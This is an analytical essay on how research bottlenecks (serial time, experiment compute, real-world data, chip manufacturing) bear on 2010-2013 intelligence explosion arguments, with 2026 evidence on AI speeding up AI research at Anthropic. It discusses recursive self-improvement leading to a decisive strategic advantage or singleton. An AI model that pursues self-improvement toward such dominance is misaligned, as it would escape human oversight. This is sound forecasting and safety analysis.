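# Research bottlenecks in the intelligence explosion arguments of 2010 to 2013

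## The intelligence explosion argument and four limits on research

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until they far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Between 2010 and 2013, a small group of philosophers and AI theorists developed it into detailed arguments. They expected the explosion to follow fairly soon after human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person, including AI research. Some of them thought that the first project to reach human-level AI might stay ahead of all others permanently.

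How fast an intelligence explosion could happen depends on how fast research can go. Research requires thought, but also waiting, computing power, observations of the world, and equipment that somebody has to build. Any of these can be a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that limits the speed of the whole process however much the other inputs grow.

### Good's argument

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), spells out Good's one-paragraph argument step by step. A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, and he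 expected it by 2000. He had written about the idea before 1965, in a paper published in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

The argument describes a feedback loop in which each system designs the next. Such a loop need not produce an explosion, because progress gradually stops if each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. The argument therefore depends heavily on what Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

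In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. A reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately when atoms split, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

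Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he is right not to, since nobody has measured a k for AI research. But the example shows the difference between how much each round of improvement returns and how long a round takes, which are easy to confuse. With shorter rounds and the same return per round, Fermi's pile could have grown about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky's picture of an explosion needs both a high return and short rounds. The rounds can be short because the AI rewrites its software or acquires more existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. He also describes two milder possibilities, a "fizzle" in which returns shrink quickly and a "combustion" in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole world economy.

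### From an explosion to a permanent lead

Good's paragraph contains nothing about who owns the machine, so the idea of a permanent winner needs a further step. Suppose one project has a lead of some months over the next when its AI begins to improve itself. If improvement is slow, the others reach the same stage a few months later and little has changed. If it is fast enough, the leader's system goes from roughly level with its rivals to far beyond them in those months, and the leader can then use that superiority to stop them from catching up.

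Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe where this ends. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological and other advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, readers argued over this definition and over whether the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru had such an advantage. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton need not be tyrannical or involve AI, and a democratic world republic could be one. Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible result wherever a single agency gained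 a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule.

An intelligence explosion could happen without giving anyone a permanent lead. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the explosion claim in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides it into three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. None of these requires one project to stay ahead. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) argued for an explosion but doubted that a lone inventor could outpace larger teams, or that a team could keep such a project secret. They were also willing to call a rise that took a century an explosion, which would leave rivals plenty of time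 to catch up.

History offers some support for treating the claims separately. In a 2008 blog exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that great accelerations have differed widely in how unequal their results were. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth. Farming and industry left a much smaller gap between the most and least successful competitors, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between them.

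The lead claim also has an independent history. According to Muehlhauser, a writer named Cade argued in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Cade attributes this rise to better political and economic decisions and doesn't mention a machine redesigning itself.

In the later literature, speed connects the two claims. In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg reported that participants at a workshop on intelligence explosions disagreed about it. Some expected self-improvement to outrun society's ability to adapt, so that the winner would take all, while others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's post, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive strategic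 advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such changes. If that is right, a bottleneck that only slows an explosion could still prevent one project from gaining a decisive advantage over the others.

### Four limits

Serial time is calendar time taken by steps that must happen one after another and that extra workers cannot shorten. Loosemore and Goertzel use the familiar example that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. Much laboratory work is also serial. For example, researchers who need to study a finished crystal have to wait for it to grow.

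Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, not the computing power used to run AI researchers or train the final model. It is like the only oven in a restaurant kitchen where twenty cooks invent recipes. Hiring twenty more cooks produces more recipes, but the restaurant can't test them any faster.

Some questions can only be settled with data from the real world. A shopkeeper who wants to know which of two window displays brings in more customers has to try both and count. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, raises the possibility that an AI would gain a great deal very quickly by reading the whole internet. That would help with questions that can be answered from what people have already observed and written down, but not with those that need new measurements.

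For AI, physical manufacturing mainly means making chips and the machines that produce them, and constructing the buildings and power supply that chips need. A design may be finished in a week and still take months to build. Loosemore and Goertzel made this point about supercomputers, writing that the world could perhaps build hundreds of the largest kind with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years.

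Faster thinking does not remove any of these limits by itself, and a piece of arithmetic shows why. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which is logically separate from Good's argument. Suppose that AI designers need two years to double the speed of computer processors, and that they then run on the processors they have designed. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. (Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would intervene well before that.)

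If making and testing the new chip adds a fixed half-year to every round, however fast the designers think, the rounds take 2½ years, 1½ years, 1 year, 9 months, and so on down towards six months. Ten doublings then take nine years instead of just under four. Growth is still very fast, with speed doubling about four times as often as it did before the designers were machines. But the explosion has turned into steady exponential growth, and its pace now depends almost entirely on the time needed to make and test each chip.

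The same reasoning applies to the other limits. A mind that runs a thousand times faster exhausts a set of observations sooner and then has to wait for new ones. It also finishes listing ideas to test sooner, but then has to wait for computers to run the tests. If the AI researchers run on the same chips that the experiments need, running more researchers leaves fewer chips for the experiments.

But the qualification "by itself" matters, because thinking can get better as well as faster. A more able researcher might settle a question with one well-chosen experiment where another would run fifty, or find a quick substitute for a slow test. Most of the early replies to the bottleneck objection rest on that possibility. How much it would help is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between fields.

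Which limits matter most also depends on the kind of explosion. The research organisation Forethought, in *three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguishes a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone, from one that also needs better chip technology and a "full-stack" one that also needs AI to improve chip production. A software explosion can run on the existing stock of chips, so manufacturing is largely irrelevant and the obvious concern is compute for experiments. A full-stack explosion depends on factories in every round of improvement.

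### What AI looked like at the time

The arguments of 2010 to 2013 were written before anything like present-day AI existed. Loosemore and Goertzel described investment in general-purpose AI as noticeably weaker than in other fields of science and technology. Chalmers thought that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware" and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers of the day also suspected that software was the biggest bottleneck.

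*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) describes a rival view, in which hardware determined when human-level AI would arrive. On this view, steady improvement in chips would produce cheap processors on a par with the human brain by, say, 2040, and human-level AI would follow within thirty years. Somebody would still have to write the software, and few people imagined getting it by training very large models on very large amounts of data.

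This expectation influenced how people viewed the limits. If the missing piece is an insight, the remaining work is mostly thinking, which faster minds would speed up. If the insight takes decades to arrive, chips will keep improving in the meantime, so the first human-level AI might have far more computing power available than it needs, a surplus known as a hardware overhang. A large lead is also easier to imagine if only one insight is missing, since one team may have it while the rest do not. *Superintelligence 6* includes a version of this idea, in which progress comes suddenly because someone finds the last key insight when much else is ready.

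Hanson disagreed at the time, citing Douglas Engelbart as a counterexample. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for building better tools, assembled a skilled team to act on the idea, and in 1968 publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was unfair because what Engelbart's team produced did too little to improve the team's own abilities.

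Modern AI research looks closer to Hanson's description on this point, though this does not mean that a loop run by AI would be weak. Good's paragraph included only the design step, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates his loop for present conditions, with an AI system that formulates research questions, designs experiments, implements them, tests the results and refines the design.

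### The analyses, and three ways to treat a limit

Most of the argument appears in five texts. Chalmers published *The Singularity* in a philosophy journal in 2010. That October, Carl Shulman and Sandberg presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a conference in Munich, on what follows if software arrives later than the hardware to run it. In March 2011, Loosemore and Goertzel published an article replying to a list of seven possible bottlenecks that Sandberg had posted to a mailing list. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote a survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, in 2012, and Yudkowsky's long technical report came out in 2013. The main dissent is Hanson's, in a separate exchange with Yudkowsky.

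An author can treat a limit on research in at least three ways, only one of which is to leave it out. In Good's paragraph, a machine designs a better machine, which then designs the next one, with no mention of anyone building or testing them.

An author may instead set the limit aside by assumption. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He adds in a footnote that resource limitations might count as defeaters, or might show that the systems never had the capacity, and that the difference will not matter much for his purposes. This is a legitimate way to isolate a question, but the conclusion then holds only where resources are sufficient.

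Other authors name a limit and argue that it will not hold research back. Loosemore and Goertzel do this with slow experiments. They observe that people who run laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow, and infer that research is probably still some way from the limits nature sets. This argument may be wrong, but readers can check it against evidence, which they cannot do when an author leaves the limit out.

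Loosemore and Goertzel argue that slow experiments are unlikely to hold up the explosion. But when they end the same paper with the prospect of a thousand years of science and technology arriving in a single year, they add in brackets the condition that the speed of physical experimentation does not become a significant factor.

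## Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon: faster thinkers and experiments that take time

Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as a set of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

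In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these periods to be conservative. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, and noted that some people would expect the last step within days.

### The induction

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, meaning a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is an example, because once it has produced a human-level system somebody can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Emulating a human brain in software is probably not, since a better emulation of the same brain is not a more intelligent brain. (He expects that emulated researchers running on fast computers would help to find another method.)

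Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. The steps might be too small to add up to much, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, reaching 100 times human intelligence takes 49 generations.

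The induction only works if the proportionality thesis holds. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural threat to it. In his example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on, a sequence that levels off about 21% above its starting point. But he is fairly optimistic about the thesis, because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. A modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would also have some of the effects of an explosion. And the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

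Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns or an upper limit on intelligence, would keep the loop from amplifying itself. A correlation obstacle arises if the ability that amplifies itself has little to do with the abilities people care about. For example, programming ability might explode without a matching improvement in the ability to do science or make peace. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave a system's ability intact but stop the system from using it. Chalmers considers these the most serious, and thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People or AI+ systems may not want to create successors, or may prevent others from doing so.

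### Where resources drop out

Chalmers counts resource limits, along with disasters, among the manifestation obstacles. He observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because some resource, such as energy, is limited. He replies that foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+, that AI+ will also find new ways to exploit energy, and that something similar applies to money.

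This answer is about the amount of resources, but a project with all the energy and money it needs can still have to wait three months for a result. Chalmers does not discuss how long experiments take when he sets out the argument and its obstacles.

The omission does not weaken the induction itself. In Chalmers's sense, a system has the capacity to do something if it would do it when sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. Computers, materials and test results can all count as part of those circumstances, which is why he can say in his footnote that it makes little difference how one classifies resource limits. But the induction establishes only that AI₂ comes some time after AI₁. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains, so that the later steps will go much faster than the first.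 The missing resources matter for this speed argument, because faster hardware shortens the thinking in each generation but shortens the other work only if that work is also computation.

Much of the wait in AI research is for programs to run. Testing a new training method means running a program, which finishes in half the time if chips become twice as fast. Chalmers's premise therefore covers part of the wait, but less than one might hope, because computing power for AI has grown largely through the use of more chips in parallel, and companies have used much of the increase for larger runs instead of quicker ones.

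### A fixed wait in every generation

The example of the speed explosion shows how much depends on this. Adding a fixed half-year to each generation raised the time for ten generations from just under four years to nine. In general, if every generation includes a wait of d years, n generations take

4(1 − ½ⁿ) + nd years.

The first term is the thinking, which can never exceed four years in total. The second is the waiting, which grows for as long as the process continues. With d = ½ and n = 10, the terms come to almost exactly 4 and 5. Other waits give very different results:

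| Wait per generation | Time for ten generations | Growth in speed once waiting dominates |
|---|---|---|
| None | just under 4 years | no limit, all within four years |
| One week | 4.2 years | doubles every week |
| Two months | 5.7 years | 64-fold a year |
| Six months | 9.0 years | 4-fold a year |
| Two years | 24.0 years | 1.4-fold a year |

A fixed wait always removes the infinity, but it doesn't necessarily make growth slow. The wait may also shrink. Suppose it starts at six months and each generation cuts it by 10%. The waits then add up to only five years, even over infinitely many generations, and the explosion is complete after nine years. A wait limits growth in the long run only if it has a minimum that no amount of intelligence can reduce. There must be one, since no experiment takes zero time, but it could be months or minutes depending on what the researchers need to find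 out.

Chalmers combines speed and intelligence in an example where each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, so that reaching AI++ takes 49 generations. The thinking still takes just under four years, and a six-month wait per generation adds 24½ years, for a total of about 28. That is within decades, so Chalmers's conclusion still holds under his own conservative definition of "soon after", but the more dramatic versions, in which the last step takes years or days, do not. With a two-month wait, the total would be about 12 years.

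### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but asks why their intelligence should then keep growing fast over several orders of magnitude. He thinks the claim that it will is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as a pond becomes harder to fish once the easiest fish have been caught. American drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued only because the industry used vastly more labour and capital. He says replacing human researchers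 with artificial ones won't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

The semiconductor case supports both sides to some extent. Productivity fell, but the doublings continued for more than forty years because inputs grew fast enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, one input, research labour, grows extremely quickly, but it is less clear that capital would grow with it.

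Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks, physical limits and the relation between computing power and intelligence. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors are already only about ten atoms across. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

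He overstates the case on bottlenecks. He first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, which is right, but in his summary he says it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. As the table above shows, a process held up for two months in every generation is slower than one with no wait, but it continues.

Thorstad's reply to the Turing comparison is stronger. One observation from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, is very weak evidence about the fortieth round of self-improvement. He adds that the comparison rests on confusing intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Chalmers had partly protected his argument by requiring proportionality only over a limited range and by allowing another ability to take the place of intelligence,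 but 49 generations is still a long way to extrapolate from one example.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote and Amdahl's law

Muehlhauser and Salamon write in footnote 21 of their 2012 survey that while machines do only some of the tasks in AI research, the tasks still done by humans are a bottleneck that holds up the rest, and that automating 100% of the tasks removes it. This reasonably explains why the last few percent of automation could matter more than all the earlier progress.

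The arithmetic behind it is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of the original time taken by the parts of a job that get faster, and let s be how many times faster they get. The whole job then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If 90% of the work goes 1,000 times faster, the result is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Making the same 90% a million times faster would raise this only to just under 10. Thorstad uses the same sum, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, when he says that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can make it at most ten times faster. Strictly, the nine-tenths must be a share of the running time, because one slow component can take longer than all the others together.

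If the remaining part is human work, automation can reduce it to almost nothing. Automating 90% of the tasks allows a tenfold speed-up, automating 99% allows a hundredfold one, and automating all of them removes the limit. But if the research includes an experiment, the time it takes to run still limits the speed-up after all the human work is automated. For example, a researcher might spend one hour setting up a small study and then wait two hours while a model trains. Automating the human work cuts the total from three hours to two, so the study goes only one and a half times as fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote leaves out this kind of delay.

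Their conclusions depend on it less than one might expect, because they decline to discuss how fast the takeoff would be or whether it would be local, meaning confined to one project. A missing delay is a serious gap in an argument for a takeoff lasting days, but a much smaller one in an argument that an intelligence explosion will happen at some point, at some speed. The footnote is a problem mainly when readers assume that fully automating the researchers' tasks would remove every limit on research.

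### How long AI experiments take

The size of the part that automation cannot shrink depends on how long experiments take, which AI companies seldom publish. The length clearly varies a great deal. Adapting a small model to a new task may take an hour or two, while the main training run of a large model takes weeks or months. In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek said the longest stage of training took just under two months on 2,048 chips.

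The half-year wait in the worked example is about three times as long as that stage, but may be too short for a generation that needs new chips. The comparison is loose because a company also runs many smaller experiments before the main run, and because a new model does not necessarily double the speed of research.

### Studies of how much faster people work

Controlled studies have so far measured how AI affects the time people spend working. The most recent study with usable numbers is from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Starting in August 2025, it paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on more than 800 tasks of their own choosing, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier study needed an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to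 9% more. The 47 new developers needed an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI avoided the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours instead of twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably worsened this selection bias. It called the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup and began to redesign the study.

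The earlier study used AI tools from February to June 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. It is still a useful warning against trusting people's own impressions of their speed, but it is badly out of date as evidence about AI in late 2026. Its successor is also out of date, though less so. Neither study involved long training runs, so they can show whether AI made programmers faster, but not what happens to research when programmers become much faster and experiments still take as long as before.

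### Anthropic in 2026

Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bear more directly on that question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's figures, by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

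In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's productivity, using assumptions that some of his colleagues disputed. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and coding and other work can partly substitute for each other, a researcher becomes about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The new code may also be wordier than the old, which would lower the estimate further.

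One commenter on the note applies Amdahl's reasoning to the same figures. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of everyone's time, infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code. Output rose eightfold, so other work did not limit the amount of code this strictly. It may still limit how much of the code is useful. The commenter suggests that a team might test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

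The most direct evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

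This was more than some informed observers had expected. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was helping Anthropic about as much as if its employees worked 1.55 times faster. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

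The doubling is good evidence against the idea that slow experiments would prevent AI from accelerating AI research at all. It also suggests that something other than the researchers' work matters a good deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must have become. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has several steps:

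- Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to do so by more than a factor of two for the whole to double, so Cotra allows a factor of two to three.
- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If this and their labour are about equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
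- Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers get about ten days' work done in a day, while the models improve only twice as fast. She calls her own figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which she finds surprisingly close, but self-reports were unreliable in METR's early developer study.

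Two simple models fit a tenfold speed-up in labour that doubles the rate of progress, but they differ widely on what larger speed-ups would achieve. In the first, research consists of work and waiting, as in Amdahl's law, and nothing shortens the waiting. To fit the figures, work must originally have taken about 56% of the time, and even infinitely fast researchers could raise the overall rate only to 2.25 times the original. In the second, labour can always partly make up for a shortage of other inputs, and each tenfold increase in labour doubles the rate again. Researchers a hundred times faster would therefore make progress at four times the original rate. Cotra's calculation assumes something like the second model, so her result cannot be used to test it against the first.

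METR's findings lean towards the second. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted that analysis, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, is more sceptical. He argues that a faster team can write and debug its tests in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a computing cluster to run them. This is true, and it is a reason to expect progress to speed up less than researchers' own work does, but it doesn't show that a ceiling is near.

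Spending on computing power may also have shortened the waiting. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling reflects what faster researchers achieve with a growing supply of chips, a more favourable case than the one Amdahl's law describes.

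### How far researchers can shorten the wait

More chips mostly let researchers run more experiments in parallel. Anthropic staff described doing this, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by a language model. One said people could try ten ideas at once and see which worked. Another said they were limited by ideas and computing power, and no longer by code.

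Running experiments in parallel saves a lot of time at first, but further savings require many more experiments. Suppose researchers want to find the point at which raising some training setting stops helping, and it could be at any of 1,024 values. If they run one experiment at a time and halve the range after each result, they need ten experiments in a row. With three at a time, they need five rounds and 15 experiments in total. With 31 at a time, they need two rounds and 62 experiments. Doing it in a single round takes 1,023. Cutting the wait from ten rounds to two therefore takes about six times as many experiments, while cutting it from two to one multiplies that larger number by more than sixteen, and no amount of computing power can reduce the wait below one round.

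Researchers can shorten a round of experiments by trying an idea on small models, which train quickly, and using the trend across several sizes to estimate its effect on a large one. This works well for measures that change smoothly with size, but less well for abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. Researchers also still have to train the large model eventually.

A more intelligent researcher could also choose experiments better. One of Anthropic's figures, again as summarised by Winsome Marketing, gives some idea of the possible gain. In a test of making a piece of research code run faster, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled human takes four to eight hours to reach about fourfold. That advantage is large, but a person can make real progress on this task within a working day, so each attempt must give its result quickly. The test is weak evidence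 about the gain on questions where a single attempt takes two months.

People can also do other work while they wait. Some of the developers in METR's study turned to unrelated work while an AI agent finished a task, and a company can similarly design its next model while the current one is training. This increases how much gets done in a year, but it helps less when the next step depends on the result of the present one. Chalmers's induction is a chain of such steps, because AIₙ has to exist before it can create AIₙ₊₁. A company could perhaps use a partly trained model, or improve a finished model with further training that takes less time than starting again. Either would shorten the wait between generations considerably, if the gains from these shorter steps are as large as those from a new model.

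## Shulman and Sandberg: spare hardware when human-level AI arrives

Shulman and Sandberg gave serial delays a much larger role than Chalmers did. In their Munich talk of October 2010, they used slow experiments and rare insights to explain why AI had progressed so little. In their argument, the same delays also affected how much computing power would be spare when human-level AI arrived. They concluded that the later it came, the more sudden the intelligence explosion would be.

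### Why a later explosion would be sharper

The talk began with an argument from several believers in a coming intelligence explosion, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec observed that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got access to faster machines, and he predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power and memory in the 2020s. In Shulman and Sandberg's version, human-level software probably follows within two decades of such hardware, which puts human-level AI before 2060. With the slightly later dates in Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, the explosion comes by 2070.

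Sandberg thought the hardware forecast was pretty plausible. He found the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion moderately plausible, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attacked the intermediate step, from hardware to software.

Shulman and Sandberg therefore looked at how much better hardware had helped AI in practice. It had brought some large gains, for example in chess, computer vision and the use of bigger datasets, but better software often seemed to bring larger ones. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research. New algorithms depend on rare insights. Adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally, so 10,000 probably can't do in one year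 what 1,000 can do in ten. Researchers also have to design and run experiments, then wait for the results before they can move ahead.

What happens after human-level AI arrives depends on whether the last obstacle to building it is hardware or software. If it is hardware, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computer they can afford is able to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as computing power grows. If the last obstacle is software, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a much faster version.

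Sandberg's dates show how large the difference could be. Suppose that the price of computing power halves every two years, and that in 2040 a project can afford to run only one human-level AI. If the software exists by then, the project can run two copies in 2042 and 32 in 2050. If the software arrives only in 2070, the same budget pays for about 33,000 copies on the first day.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early explosion that starts at roughly the pace of Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion. The sharp version worried him more, because it would leave little time to make the AI safe and would give strong advantages to whoever moved first. Faster progress in software, or slower progress in chips, could therefore make the world safer. He considered both,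 but expected the software to be very hard to speed up and asked who would want to slow down Moore's law.

### Delays that drop out of the argument

In Sandberg's summary, serial bottlenecks hold up AI research until human-level AI exists. After that, he counts only hardware, and treats an AI's effective intelligence as proportional to how much fast hardware it has. But the intelligence explosion consists of AI research, so serial bottlenecks could hold it up too. If 10,000 people can't do in one year the research that 1,000 can do in ten, the argument needs a reason to think that copies of an AI could.

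The size of this effect matters a great deal. Economists often assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to some power λ, which is at most one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) attributes a λ below one to the stepping-on-toes effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Tom Davidson, who models intelligence explosions, has suggested a λ of about 0.4, but says there is very little evidence about its value and that it might be as low as 0.2.

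With a λ of 0.4, ten times as many people achieve about 2.5 times as much in a year. So 10,000 people achieve in one year about a quarter of what 1,000 achieve in ten, much as Shulman and Sandberg supposed. The same λ makes the 33,000 copies of 2070 only 64 times as productive as a single copy, though a 64-fold jump overnight would still be a sharp explosion. A λ of 0.2 makes them only eight times as productive.

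Copies might even be worse than people in this respect. A reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft survey objected that copies with the same interests would follow the same references and neglect the same ideas, so a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Giving the copies different instructions or training would probably help.

Spare hardware can also make each copy faster, as Sandberg mentions. One fast researcher can quickly do sequential work that can't be divided among many researchers, so speed helps with two of the three bottlenecks, rare insights and work that doesn't scale with headcount. It helps much less with the third, waiting for results.

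In the speed explosion, a fixed wait in every round was enough to rule out infinite growth in a finite time. Ord proves that this holds however quickly the improvements grow. He calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the "generation time". Growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than exponential if each generation multiplies ability by more than the last.

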